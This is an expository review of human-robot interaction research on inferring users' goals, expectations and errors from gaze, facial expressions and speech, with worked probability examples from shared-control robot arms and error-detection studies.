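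Facial expressions depend on more than how likely and how desirable an outcome is. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* lists other factors that shape emotions, including who caused an event and whether the person could have influenced it. A user may look annoyed when the robot slips and embarrassed when their own push goes wrong, even if both events were equally unlikely and unwelcome. An experiment on reactions to a robot therefore also has to control for who seems to be at fault.

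### When likelihood and value affect each other

In the first invented example, the effects of likelihood and value add together. If people instead looked at likely gains on 90% of trials, making an outcome likely would increase looking by 30 percentage points for losses and 45 for gains. An observer would then have to know what a person wanted before judging how much a look showed about what that person expected. Gaze would show a pattern like this if it followed expected value, because multiplying likelihood by value makes each matter more when the other is high.

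The letter experiments offer some evidence against a strong interaction of this kind. If likelihood had mattered more for gains than for losses, people would have been slower overall after loss cues than after gain cues, but Kress and colleagues report no such difference.

An apparent interaction can also come from measuring looks in percentages. In the two-weight model, two places that attract the eyes equally each receive 50% of looks. If making an outcome likely adds one unit of pull to its place, that place's share rises to 73%. If making the outcome a gain adds another unit, the share rises to 88%. An unlikely gain would already receive 73% of looks, so likelihood adds 23 points for a loss but only 15 for a gain, even though it adds the same pull in both cases. Measuring looks as odds avoids this problem, because each unit of pull multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

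Hopes that change what people believe are harder to control for. Singh and colleagues asked participants beforehand how often they would win money after an even-odds cue, and participants' answers were reliably above half. Partly for this reason, the researchers left trials with that cue out of their analysis. The same kind of optimism could explain why the students in the earlier experiment found gains sooner than losses at even odds. They may have been faster because they thought a gain was more likely, not because they wanted it.

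This would also change the interpretation of the first invented example. Suppose the likely outcomes had an 80% chance and the unlikely ones a 20% chance. The 60-point difference in probability added 30 points of looking, or half a point of looking per point of probability. If people think a gain is 10 points more likely than a loss with the same odds, 5 of the 15 points credited to value are due to expectation. To check for this, researchers can ask people how likely they think each outcome is and use the answers in place of the official odds. That would also help when the cues are less accurate than stated, since participants who notice that a 90% cue is often wrong will stop believing it. But the answers are an imperfect substitute, because people's eye movements and stated expectations can differ.

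Looking at something may also make people want it more. *Overt Attention toward Appetitive Cues Enhances Their Subjective Value* reports a similar effect in monkeys that were free to look at cues for different amounts of juice. If it also occurs in people, a user who keeps checking the shelf while working out the controls may want cup B more by the time they push the stick. Their looks would then be evidence of what they want, even though they first looked to find out where the hand would go.

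## Gaze while operating assistive robots

Assistive robot arms help people who have little use of their own arms to eat, drink and pick things up. Many users steer them with a joystick, which is slow, so researchers have tried to infer from users' eye movements which object they want, so that the robot can help them reach it. Unlike most laboratory tasks, operating a robot arm can take minutes, offers several objects to choose from, and has the user watch the robot move by itself.

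### How a robot infers a goal from the joystick

In shared control, a robot guesses the user's goal and adds its own motion to the user's commands. Aronson and Admoni, in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation* (2022), use a method that Shervin Javdani and colleagues developed. It starts from a list of possible goals, such as two cups. For each goal g, the software calculates Q_g(x, u), which measures how good a command u is for someone who wants that goal when the robot is in position x. It then predicts the user's commands by the same rule as the earlier model of a push:

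P(u | x, g) ∝ exp Q_g(x, u)

Here, though, Q depends on what the controls really do and not on what the user believes they do. After each command, Bayes' rule updates the probability of each goal:

P(g | all commands so far) ∝ P(u | x, g) × P(g | earlier commands)

The robot then picks the motion a for which Σ P(g) Q_g(x, a) is highest. This sum is the motion's average value across the goals, weighted by how likely each goal is. The robot can therefore help before the goal is certain. For example, if one cup is ahead to the left and the other to the right, moving forward is useful for both.

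Other systems blend the two commands. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, use this rule:

motion = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

The robot's share α rises with its confidence in a goal, up to 0.8. Confidence is 0.3 times the agreement between the user's command and the direction of the object, plus 0.7 times a measure of closeness that approaches 1 as the hand reaches the object. When the hand is right beside cup A, a command straight towards the cup gives a confidence of 1, and a command straight away from it gives 0.4.

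Neither method accounts for a user who has misunderstood the controls. If the user wants cup B on the shelf but has the arm in the sliding mode, a push sends the hand towards cup A. Because the command points at cup A and the hand gets closer to it, the robot raises its estimate that the user wants cup A and helps the hand get there. In a study of a related problem with 18 users, Belsare and colleagues found that shared control worked badly when the robot's list of objects was wrong or incomplete, and that updating the list with a camera on the robot's wrist largely solved this. But a camera pointed at the table cannot detect that the user is wrong about the mode.

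As long as users follow the model, the joystick alone is often enough. Aronson and Admoni prove this for two goals by calculating the robot's regret, which is how much worse its motion is than the best one for the user's true goal. With n possible actions, and once wrong actions are costly enough, the average regret is at most

R_max / [1 + exp(R_min) / (n − 1)]

Here R_min and R_max are the penalties for the least bad and the worst wrong action. With five actions and a penalty of 5 units for every wrong one, the limit is 0.13. With a penalty of 10, it falls to 0.002, because the user more reliably gives the command that reveals the goal when a mistake carries a larger penalty.

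Aronson and Admoni point out that the guarantee no longer holds if users act mistakenly, so it doesn't protect against mode errors. It can also fail when users understand the controls perfectly, because the modes limit what they can express. Someone who wants the left cup may begin by moving the hand forward, as would someone who wants the right one. A robot programmed with the goal could move forward and left at once, but the joystick input doesn't indicate which cup the user wants until the user starts to steer sideways. An early look at the left cup could indicate the goal sooner.

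### From eye positions to a goal

*Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation* (Aronson, Almutlak and Admoni, 2021) tested how well gaze predicts an operator's goal. It used the HARMONIC data set, recordings of 24 people using a robot arm to spear one of three marshmallows on a plate. Participants said which marshmallow they wanted, then steered the arm using its three control modes while wearing an eye tracker. Each made five attempts at each of four levels of robot assistance.

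The software first separates fixations from saccades. It models eye speeds as a mixture of two bell curves, one slow and one fast, and assigns each sample to one of them. A run of slow samples counts as a fixation. So does smooth pursuit, because only the object the person is looking at matters. In this study, the researchers then labelled each fixation by hand according to its target: one of the marshmallows, the fork or the robot's hand, another part of the robot, or nothing identifiable.

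To preserve some information about duration, the software writes each label once for every full 250 milliseconds of the fixation, but at least once and at most three times. Looking at the fork for 600 milliseconds and then at the left marshmallow for 300 becomes "fork, fork, left".

A hidden Markov model then scores the sequence. It represents the person as moving between a few unobserved states, in this case three. Each state has its own probabilities of producing a look at each object and of leading to each of the other states. Aronson and colleagues trained one model for each marshmallow, using attempts in which people had wanted that marshmallow. Each model gives a new sequence a probability, and the software scales the three probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if their natural logarithms are −40, −42 and −43 before scaling, the three goals get about 84%, 11% and 4%.

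For comparison, the researchers also tried counting fixations, with each goal's probability proportional to the exponential of its count. Three fixations on the left marshmallow, two on the middle one and none on the right one would give about 71%, 26% and 4%. The sequence model can do better when people look at another marshmallow on their way to the one they want, because it has learned that such glances occur.

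The table compares the methods on 64 attempts. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The last column shows how far into an attempt a typical correct prediction stopped changing, excluding attempts where the method's starting guess was already right.

| Method | Correct predictions | Median probability given to the true goal | Prediction settled after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick | 34 (53%) | 0.48 | 45% of the attempt |
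| Counts of fixations | 37 (58%) | 0.83 | 32% |
| Sequence of fixations | 43 (67%) | 0.99 | 9% |
| Sequence, tested on new people | 38 (59%) | 0.99 | – |

Gaze seems to reveal the goal earlier than the joystick does, although the joystick's figure in the last column comes from only nine attempts. The advantage in accuracy is less certain, because with 64 attempts each percentage has a margin of error of about 12 points. When the researchers tested the sequence model on people it had not been trained on, it was right just once more than the simple count. A robot would also start without data from a new user, so the order of people's looks may add little until the robot has collected some.

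The sequence model was also far too confident. It typically assigned the true goal a probability of 99%, but it was wrong in a third of attempts, often assigning the true goal a probability near zero. A robot that relied on these probabilities would commit to a goal that the evidence only somewhat favored.

One reason for the errors is that only 16% of fixations in the data set were on a goal object, or about ten of the 60 in a typical attempt. In six attempts, the researchers found no looks at a goal. People can remember where a marshmallow is or see it in their peripheral vision, so they don't always need to look directly at it. Whether the prediction from gaze was right in an attempt showed no clear relation to whether the prediction from the joystick was (χ²(1) = 0.03, p = 0.85). If their errors were independent, at least one of the two would be right about 85% of the time, but the robot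 would still have to work out which.

The researchers kept only the successful attempts from what should have been 120 without assistance. The test therefore excludes anyone who confused the modes and never reached a marshmallow, which limits what the study can show about mistaken users.

### How often people look before they push

A look just before a joystick movement would be the best evidence of what the user expects that movement to do. Aronson, Santini and colleagues (2018), in *Eye-Hand Behavior in Human-Robot Shared Manipulation*, measured how often such looks occur when able-bodied people spear food with a robot arm. In 76% of attempts, people looked at the food before they first moved the robot. But when people had no assistance, only 14% of the one-second periods before a joystick movement contained a look at the food. At that rate, an observer would get an average of one informative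 look for about every seven movements.

People look ahead more consistently when they use their own hands than when they operate a robot. Aronson and Admoni cite a study of sandwich-making in which 87% of reaches came with a fixation on the target. One likely reason for the difference is that people can feel where their own hand is but have to watch a robot's. The robot operators checked the food more often while moving the fork forwards or backwards than while rotating it, so looks at the food may be scarcest in the rotating modes.

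Recordings of a real task can also lose much of their data. After Aronson and colleagues removed attempts with poor tracking, 36% remained. In these, pupils were about 2.5% larger when people used the joystick than when the robot did the whole task. This difference is nearly as large as the one between pupil responses to right and wrong answers in the letter-and-colour task described earlier. A robot using pupil size to detect surprise would have to allow for the effort of steering.

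### A robot that responded to gaze as it happened

The 2022 study by Aronson and Admoni used the gaze of 12 participants while they were steering a robot. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, they controlled the laboratory's robot from home over a video link, with an eye tracker attached to a laptop. They had to pick up one of two cups whose handles pointed in different directions. The robot's hand started midway between the cups. People generally began by moving it forward and tilting it, which they had to do for either cup, and only then moved it sideways and rolled it to match a particular handle.

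Each person made four attempts with a robot that inferred the goal from the joystick, four with one that used gaze and four with one that used both. The gaze software was a version of the earlier sequence model, trained on HARMONIC, and it now labelled fixations automatically by finding the nearest object. To combine the two signals, the robot multiplied their probabilities:

P(g | gaze, joystick) ∝ P(g | gaze) × P(g | joystick)

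If the joystick input gave cup A an 80% chance and gaze gave cup B a 90% chance, the products would be 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for cup A and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for cup B, so cup B would have a 69% chance. Like Genua and colleagues' model, the formula treats gaze and joystick input as independent once the goal is fixed. A mistaken belief about the mode breaks that assumption if it affects both where the user looks and how they move the joystick.

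Most participants did not seem to use their eyes to control the robot. Eight of the 12 did not notice that any version of the robot responded to gaze, and only one correctly identified which versions did.

The joystick estimate rose gradually during an attempt. The gaze estimate usually stayed near 50% until the first fixation on a cup, and then jumped to nearly 100%. In the 47 attempts with both signals, gaze gave a prediction within the first 20 seconds in 21, later in nine, and never in 17. The robot could help for roughly 20 seconds without knowing the goal.

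Attempts with an early gaze prediction were shorter than joystick-only attempts (p < 0.008) and attempts with a late prediction (p < 0.006). If the reported interval uses natural logarithms, joystick-only attempts took 8% to 82% longer than those with early predictions. People also spent a smaller share of the time pushing the joystick in attempts with early predictions than in joystick-only attempts (p < 0.02).

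The researchers did not assign people to look early, so those who did may have had a clearer plan and would perhaps have finished sooner anyway. The analysis also treated every attempt as a separate observation, although each person made several. But the robot's assistance supports the researchers' explanation. Its sideways help, which depended on the goal, began earlier when gaze allowed an early prediction, while its forward help was the same in every case.

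Across all attempts, adding gaze to the joystick did not reduce the time people took or how much they had to steer, and it did not improve their ratings. Early predictions may have been too rare to make a difference, or bad ones may have cancelled out the benefit. Earlier results were similarly mixed. Yosef Razin and Karen Feigh found in 2017 that a robot's motion predicted its operator's task better than gaze did, and that adding gaze did not help. In a 2019 study by Janis Stolzenwald and Walterio Mayol-Cuevas, people played a tile-placing game with a handheld robotic pointer. They did better when the pointer used their gaze to help rather than hinder them, but no better than when it did nothing.

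The robot that relied only on gaze was clearly worse, and people took longer with it than with either of the other robots. In 33 of 95 attempts, the eye tracker recorded no look at either cup that could have revealed which one the user wanted. In those attempts, the robot helped with the movements that both cups required and left the rest to the user.

### When watching the wrong cup confirms the error

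Wrong predictions did more harm than missing ones. If a user's attention wandered to the other cup, or the tracker placed their look on the wrong cup, the robot headed for the cup they didn't want. To steer away and avoid a collision, the user had to watch the robot's hand and the cup it was approaching, and the robot treated these looks as further evidence that the user wanted that cup. When the robot used only gaze, even pushing the stick fully towards the other cup did not change its prediction. One participant said it was "like trying to hold onto a slimy eel".

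An invented example shows how fast this can go wrong. Suppose the robot multiplies the odds of a cup by four each time the user looks at it. The user wants cup B, but the robot's hand is approaching cup A, so 60% of the user's fixations are on cup A, 10% are on cup B and the rest are on the robot. On average, each fixation then doubles the odds of cup A. Starting from even odds, one stray glance at cup A raises its odds to 4 to 1, and five more fixations would typically raise them to 128 to 1.

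The looks in this loop were good evidence of what the user expected, since the hand was heading for the wrong cup. The robot mistakenly treated them as evidence of what the user wanted. A better model would make the probability of a look depend on where the robot is going. Suppose that while the hand approaches cup A, people look at the cup on 70% of fixations if they want it and 60% if they don't. Each look then multiplies the odds that they want it by only about 1.2. The robot would learn little from the user watching the cup it is approaching, and much more from a joystick correction.

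Some participants gave up and took the cup the robot had chosen. A robot that learned preferences from the cups people ended up with would count this as a success and repeat the mistake with higher confidence.

### Choosing from a menu and teaching by example

Natural gaze is easier to use when the person does not have to operate anything. In 2016, Chien-Ming Huang and Bilge Mutlu built a robot that served people choosing from a menu. It predicted each person's choice from their gaze and began to move before they had finished choosing, which improved task performance. In related work from 2015, Huang, Mutlu and colleagues used features such as how long people looked at each object to predict the intended one, with 86% accuracy when gaze data were available. Someone reading a menu has no controls to misunderstand, so their gaze mostly reflects what they are thinking of having. The system is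 therefore a good test of whether a robot can infer what people want, but it does not test whether a robot can infer what they expect to happen.

A robot can also use gaze to infer why a person did something. In *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019) had 20 people, half of them experienced with robots, teach a robot to pour pasta and to place a ladle on a table. They taught each task both by doing it themselves in front of the robot and by moving the robot's arm through it by hand.

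The ladle task was deliberately ambiguous. A red plate and a yellow bowl stood side by side with a gap between them, and the researchers told people to put the ladle either to the left of the plate or to the right of the bowl. Both instructions led to the same gap, so a robot that recorded only where the ladle ended up could not determine where to put it if somebody later moved the plate. Saran and colleagues report that people's gaze helped to reveal which instruction they were following.

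They also added gaze to a method that infers rewards from demonstrations. This reduced policy loss, a measure of how far the robot's learned behaviour falls short of the best possible, by 67% when people had done the task themselves and by 54% when they had moved the robot's arm. Moving the arm produced messier data, with people's gaze switching between objects about 12 times as often as when they poured the pasta themselves, partly because they kept glancing at the robot's gripper.

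These gains depend on the teachers being right about what their actions would do. People pouring pasta with their own hands nearly always are.

### Unusual looks as signs of trouble

In their 2018 paper on error detection, Aronson and Admoni suggested that a robot could also watch for looks that do not fit the task. The robot would learn what people normally look at while steering and treat a poor match as a sign that something unexpected had happened. It would not need a list of everything that might go wrong, and where the person looked would offer a clue to the cause.

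They gave two examples from recordings of people spearing food. When the robot's arm blocked the view of the target, people moved their heads sideways to see round it. When the robot's elbow was about to get in the way, people looked at the elbow, although they normally looked at the fork or the food. The robot could respond by briefly taking control, moving its elbow while keeping the fork in place, and handing control back.

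Each pattern appeared at least five times, but these are case studies, and Aronson and Admoni had not built a detector. They started from attempts that had gone wrong and described where the users looked. To calculate a likelihood ratio, a robot would also need data on how often people look at the elbow when nothing is wrong. Such looks may not be rare. In an attempt that the 2018 study of eye-hand behaviour presents as typical, the user spent about 12 seconds rotating the fork and looking at different parts of the robot, presumably to check for collisions. A detector that treated any look at the arm as a sign of trouble would have raised an alarm throughout that time.

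An observer also cannot tell from an unusual look what kind of problem there is. A user who looks at the robot's elbow may have expected the arm to bend differently, or may have foreseen the problem and be checking how much room is left. A user interrupted by a friend will also look away from the task, without having predicted anything wrongly.

### Deliberate looks as commands

Several systems from 2026 avoid the difficulty of interpreting natural gaze by asking users to look at things on purpose. *Intent at a Glance* (Tay, Yan et al., 2026) describes GAMMA, a system in which a user wearing camera glasses gives an instruction by looking at one object and then another for two seconds each. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, infers what the user wants done with the objects. If the user looks at a glass of milk and then at a microwave, the model has to infer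 that the robot should open the microwave door and put the milk inside. The robot then carries out the task by itself.

The best of five models correctly interpreted 94% of 30 laboratory scenes and 73% of 45 everyday scenes. For the everyday scenes, it chose from ten descriptions. The researchers had marked the gaze points on those scenes themselves, so these figures measure the model's commonsense reasoning more than its ability to handle real eye movements.

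Six healthy students then used the robot. They took less than half as long with GAMMA as with a panel of on-screen buttons, which moved the arm for as long as the user looked at them. Yet four of the six preferred the panel, mainly because it gave them more control. GAMMA usually identified what users wanted but often failed to grasp the object properly, and they could not correct it partway through, as they could with the panel when they saw an error developing.

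Another design puts pictograms on objects, such as a "drink" symbol on a cup, and the user looks at the symbol to start the task. Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and Van Laerhoven (2026) tested this design in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms*. In an ordinary test, 74 selections led to 34 instructions, of which 97.1% were right. Fewer than half of the selections therefore produced a correct instruction, though users could look again. The paper's highest figure for correct interpretation, 97.9%, comes from a test in which the user and the robot were facing different objects, and the system sent 45 instructions when it should have sent almost none. The only participant was a member of the research team, and the tests did not include a moving robot.

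People who deliberately use their gaze to control a robot can also be mistaken about how the controls work. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 24 people without motor impairments selected tasks by looking at objects. They seemed to be controlling the robot, but an experimenter who could see their gaze on a monitor started each task. Two participants did not know whether the robot would stop if they looked away while it was working. A user who thinks it will stop may look away to prevent an accident, but a robot that uses gaze only to choose objects will keep going.

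The same researchers also surveyed 14 people with severe motor disabilities, nine relatives or friends of disabled people, and 11 medical professionals. After watching a video of the robot, 17 of the 34 said that they or the person they cared for could use it, three said they could not, and 14 gave no answer. None of them operated the robot during the study, and only one of those asked had ever used a robotic arm.

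Results from able-bodied people may not carry over to this group. Drooping eyelids, fatigue and misaligned eyes can make tracking worse, and someone who cannot turn their head has to look at objects from the edge of the tracker's range. In the study with 24 people, participants looked down at the object nearest them, and the tracker recorded more than half a second of gaze on it in only 38% of selections, compared with 92% for a cup. Practice may also matter, because a person who uses the same robot arm every day should make fewer mode errors than a student who has had five minutes to learn, but may look at familiar objects less often.

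Research on natural gaze also continues. Kuang and Agarwal (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a program that uses video to predict where people will look and what they will do next. For its new data set, they chose cooking because gaze and action match closely there. They left out football and basketball, where the match is weak, and music, where gaze is more diffuse. Training a program on what people went on to do teaches it to predict their actions, including their mistakes, but not what outcome they had in mind when they made a mistake.

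### What a predicted goal leaves out

The shared-control systems described here represent the user's mental state with a single variable, the goal that the user wants to reach. They assume that the user's actions are sensible ways of reaching it and so, in effect, that the user expects to reach it. This simplification is reasonable when the controls are easy to use. When the user makes a mode error, however, it can lead the robot to the wrong cup even if the user is looking at the right one.

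Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user is equally likely to want cup A or cup B, and that 5% of users are wrong about the mode. Users push forward with probability 0.9 if they think this will move the hand towards the cup they want, and 0.1 if they think it will move the hand towards the other cup. Each look is independent and lands on cup B with probability 0.5 if the user wants cup B and 0.2 if they want cup A. A user pushes forward twice in quick succession, which moves the hand towards cup A, and looks at cup B three times.

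A robot that considers only goals will estimate a 16% chance that the user wants cup B, because it takes the two pushes as strong evidence for cup A. A robot that also considers that the user may be mistaken about the mode will estimate 50%. Of that, 41 percentage points come from the possibility that the user wants cup B and thinks the push will reach it. The first robot would go on helping the hand towards cup A, while the second would have good reason to stop and ask.

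In this example the looks depend only on what the user wants, but they still help to reveal a false belief, because the pushes make little sense for someone who wants cup B and understands the controls. The robot must also have some idea of what the user can do, because the resigned user from the earlier example, whose mode button was stuck, would push and look in the same way.

To use such a model with real people, researchers would need to know how users move their eyes when they are wrong about the controls. HARMONIC records which marshmallow people said they wanted, but not where they thought each push of the joystick would take the fork. An experimenter could obtain both by assigning the goal and occasionally changing the control mode without telling the user. The user's next push would then be based on a false belief that the experimenter knows about.

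## Facial and spoken reactions to robot errors

If an experimenter secretly changes the arm's mode and the user's next push sends the hand the wrong way, the user may frown, raise their eyebrows or say "not that one". An ordinary camera and microphone can record these reactions without an eye tracker or electrodes, so robotics researchers have often tried to detect errors from people's faces and voices. This works only if people show what they feel, and experiments on surprise suggest they often don't.

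### Surprised people with neutral faces

Reisenzein, Bördgen and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence for Strong Dissociation Between Emotion and Facial Displays*, surprised 220 adults in eight experiments and filmed their faces. Each time, they gave participants a reason to expect one thing and then did another. In the first experiment, participants pressed a button to show where a dot had appeared, and after 37 similar trials the screen's appearance suddenly changed. In other experiments, the computer seemed to break down, or participants unexpectedly saw a picture of their own face.

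Since Darwin, psychologists have described the expression of surprise as raised eyebrows, widened eyes and a dropped jaw. Only 11% of participants showed even one of these (4% to 25% across the experiments), and none showed all three.

In the first experiment, all but one of 60 participants reported at least some surprise, and they took an average of 435 milliseconds longer than usual to press the button. Yet only three of the 57 with usable recordings showed any part of the facial expression of surprise. When the computer seemed to break down, all 25 participants' pupils dilated to some degree, but only one person's eyes widened and nobody's eyebrows rose.

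The expression was hardly more common among people who said they were very surprised (12.6%), so weak surprise does not seem to explain its rarity. Politeness does not seem to explain it either, since leaving people alone in the room made no reliable difference. In the seventh experiment, electrodes over the muscle that raises the eyebrows detected only two more cases among 28 people, so the camera was not missing many small movements. The muscle relaxed in 15 of the 28, but this relaxation did not recur in the last experiment, so an unusually still face is not a dependable sign of surprise either.

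Participants were mostly unaware of this. In the four experiments where they were asked, 76% believed they had shown at least one part of the expression. Reisenzein and colleagues suggest that people infer their facial expression from how surprised they feel. A photograph of Grace with surprise blended into her face therefore matches what people think surprise looks like, but a real Grace would often have shown no surprise on her face.

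A visible expression can still be good evidence. Suppose that surprised users show part of the expression 11% of the time and unsurprised users 1% of the time, roughly the rate in ordinary trials of the first experiment. A raised eyebrow would favour surprise by 11 to 1, while a neutral face would count against surprise by only about 1.1 to 1. But the 1% comes from people sitting quietly at a computer. In a kitchen, people also raise their eyebrows when they talk, joke or greet somebody.

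Amusement is easier to see than surprise. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (2013), a review of laboratory experiments, reports that amusement usually comes with a smile, whereas surprise and disgust produce their traditional expressions only in a minority of cases. In the experiment with electrodes, 24 of the 28 people smiled when they saw their own face. Among those who also raised their eyebrows, the smile usually came one to three seconds later. A robot that checked the user's face only during the smile could mistake amusement at an error for satisfaction with the result.

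### Reactions before the outcome

People can also react to what they think is about to happen. Parreira, Gowdru Lingaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Idea, Right?*, showed 29 people 30 short videos of humans and robots doing things that might go wrong, such as swinging on a rope towards a tree branch. Each video stopped before the outcome. Participants predicted whether the situation would end "well" or "poorly", then watched the rest, while their own webcams recorded their faces.

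People's faces moved more when they expected a bad ending. They frowned, widened their eyes or smiled, and some looked surprised at first and then laughed. When they expected a good ending, they mostly looked neutral. Twelve of 17 measures of facial movement differed reliably between the two predictions. However, the analysis seems to have compared about 77,000 individual video frames, and successive frames of one face are far from independent.

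Programs trained on these movements did poorly with new people. The best version of each of four types of program identified the person's prediction with 51% to 55% accuracy. About 53% of the frames came from videos that people expected to end well, so a program that always gave that answer would have been about as accurate. When the researchers kept only the 14 people with visible reactions, accuracy rose to between 58% and 60%.

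If a program recognised each of the two predictions 55% of the time, each video would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. The program would need about 137 trials to match the evidence from three independent looks at cup B, compared with about 34 by the same calculation for the hypothetical camera that could barely detect surprise.

A neutral face is more informative when the person is known to be expressive. Suppose that expressive users frown at 60% of unwelcome outcomes and 10% of welcome ones, and that the other half of users never frown. A frown multiplies the odds of an unwelcome outcome by 6, and, like a look ahead, it is equally strong evidence whether or not the robot already knows that the user is expressive. A neutral face multiplies those odds by 0.44 if the user is known to be expressive, but by only 0.74 if the robot doesn't know. A robot could find out whether a user is expressive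 during a short calibration session. It should not assume that a person who shows no reaction is content.

Even a perfect reading of the answer would not isolate what people expected, because to answer "poorly", a person has to think an outcome likely and also judge it to be bad. Two viewers may both expect a robot to fall over during a football match but answer differently because they support opposing teams. The answers may also not reflect what people first thought. In pilot tests, Parreira and colleagues found that some people reasoned about why a video existed. For example, somebody might expect a man on a tall building to come to harm, but answer "well" because people don't usually post videos of fatal falls.

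Because facial reactions reflect both expectation and dislike, a robot could still use them to tell the mistaken joystick user from the resigned one, if it compared the user's face before and after the outcome, as observers did with Grace. But the robot would have to read both expressions correctly, and the programs in the Bad Idea study could barely read a single expression.

### The ERR@HRI challenges

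Since 2024, the ERR@HRI competitions have invited teams to detect robot errors from people's behaviour. The first two supplied processed measurements from people talking to robots. The third, described in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), supplied raw video and was the first to ask teams to interpret reactions that came before an outcome.

One task used the Bad Idea recordings. The organisers' baseline program scored an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.564. This means that, given one video that a person expected to end poorly and one that they expected to end well, the program would rank them correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 180 test videos from six people, the margin of error is at least eight percentage points, so the baseline may have been no better than guessing.

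The other task used the Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) data set, in which 45 people watched 46 videos. Forty showed a human or a robot failing, and six showed no failure. Programs had to tell from a viewer's face whether the video showed a failure. The labels describe the videos, not the viewers' thoughts, so a viewer who expected the failure or never noticed it still counts as reacting to one.

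In the test set, 87% of the recordings came from failure videos, so a program that always answered "failure" would be right 87% of the time. To discourage this, the organisers used macro F1, which scores each kind of video separately and averages the two scores. F1 is high only if a program finds most examples of a kind and raises few false alarms. Always answering "failure" would score 0.46, and the baseline scored 0.502. The baseline's published scores imply that it recognised about 259 of the 283 failure recordings but only four of the 43 without a failure. It answered "failure" about 91% of the time for both kinds of video, so that answer was almost worthless as evidence of a failure.

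The imbalance is reversed when a robot is at work, because most of its movements go right. A program that had learned to predict failure 87% of the time would constantly interrupt its user.

Nine teams signed up and three submitted valid entries, each of which beat a baseline on at least one task. Parreira and colleagues do not report the teams' scores, and a program could beat either baseline and still be nearly useless.

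Larger general-purpose models do not yet seem able to anticipate what people will do. *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026) compared people with vision-language models at predicting from video whether somebody was about to interact with a robot. People did fairly well, but the models often based their predictions only on whether the person was approaching, or on irrelevant details, and larger models were not clearly better. In one test with 100 examples, letting a model reason before it answered raised the share of interactions it caught from 36% to 72%. Its F1 rose only from 0.42 to 0.47, which implies that about two thirds of its positive answers were wrong when it reasoned first. The results are preliminary, and the task concerns what a person will do next rather than what outcome they expect.

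### A robot that asks after a reaction

A robot can use weak evidence if it only has to decide when to ask a question. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a robot arm that does this. Cameras track the user's facial movements, and a program flags a possible error if more than half of the last four seconds looks like a reaction to one. A language model also checks the user's speech for remarks such as "you missed it". If the robot is moving or has moved in the last three seconds, it responds to a reaction by pausing and asking something like "Is everything going according to plan?" Otherwise it ignores the reaction. If the user says nothing is wrong, the robot becomes less sensitive to their facial movements for a while.

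The researchers tested the robot with 28 people. Half used this version and half used one that waited for them to report errors. The participants built a small bench from pipes and then packed food and office supplies into boxes. The robot made planned errors, such as fetching a pipe of the wrong colour or putting a jar of nuts in with the office supplies.

| | Robot that asks | Robot that waits |
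|---|---|---|
| Errors detected, assembly | 100% | 100% |
| Errors detected, packing | 100% | 91.7% |
| Average delay, assembly | 9.0 seconds | 11.2 seconds |
| Average delay, packing | 4.8 seconds | 6.7 seconds |

Reactions led to 38.5% of the first robot's detections during assembly and 53.8% during packing. Users reported the rest. The percentages in the table are based only on errors that participants noticed and remembered afterwards, so they do not show how many errors both the person and the robot missed.

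Part of the gain in speed came from faster reports. During packing, detection through reactions took 5.4 seconds on average, while people using the same robot reported errors after 4.0 seconds, compared with 6.7 seconds for people using the other robot. Being asked may have made people more willing to speak up, but with 14 people in each group, the faster group may also have included more outspoken people.

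The delays are too long to prevent most errors. During assembly, detection through reactions took 7.7 seconds on average. A hand moving at 20 centimetres per second would travel about a metre and a half in that time, and the joystick user's robot would have reached cup A well before then. A delayed reaction is also harder to connect to its cause. The three-second rule helps with this, but the robot will miss reactions from people who take longer to realise that something is wrong.

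Stiber and colleagues do not report how often the robot asked when nothing was wrong. Without that number, nobody can calculate how much evidence the reactions provided, because a robot that asked after every movement would also find every error its user had noticed. Participants did not seem to mind the unnecessary questions, and some took them as a sign that the robot was paying attention. But the session lasted about 50 minutes, and someone who used the arm every day might soon tire of the questions.

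Participants' spoken answers were much more informative than their facial expressions. One participant told the robot exactly what they had wanted by explaining that an item belonged in the food box, not the office box. However, the planned errors were all the robot's. To find out whether the joystick user had misunderstood the controls, the robot would have to ask what they had expected the push to do.

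People do not always tell a robot about its mistakes. One participant felt uncomfortable doing so and was relieved when the robot asked. Such a person may react to a mistake without reporting it, so it helps if the robot watches for both reactions and reports.

### Mistakes that people notice but do not show

In conversation, people have less reason to react to a robot's errors. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of 40 people who each had six conversations about recipes with a robot that had an animated face. The robot sometimes interrupted, said too much or too little, or made irrelevant comments. After each exchange, the person pressed a button to indicate whether the robot had made a mistake. The labels therefore record what the person thought, unlike failure labels taken from a video.

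People marked 27% of about 2,600 exchanges as mistakes, but their faces showed little sign of it. The best program for detecting the mistakes from people's faces had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The same kind of program scored 0.78 on short internet clips showing either obvious confusion or a neutral face, so it could recognise confusion when people displayed it clearly.

Human observers did no better with the conversations. Seventeen people watched 20 silent clips, and the person in the video had judged that six of them contained a mistake. The observers were right 56% of the time, but they would have been right 70% of the time if they had called every clip fine. They identified half of the mistakes and wrongly suspected 41% of the other clips, a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. They agreed with one another no more than chance would predict.

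Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without communicating it. Participants in the experiment had little reason to communicate it, since they already had a button for feedback, the mistakes did not affect them, and the robot never responded to their expressions. The observers also could not hear anything, so the study does not show how much people's words or tone of voice would have revealed. People would probably be more expressive if a mistake affected them, for example if a robot were about to drop their dinner.

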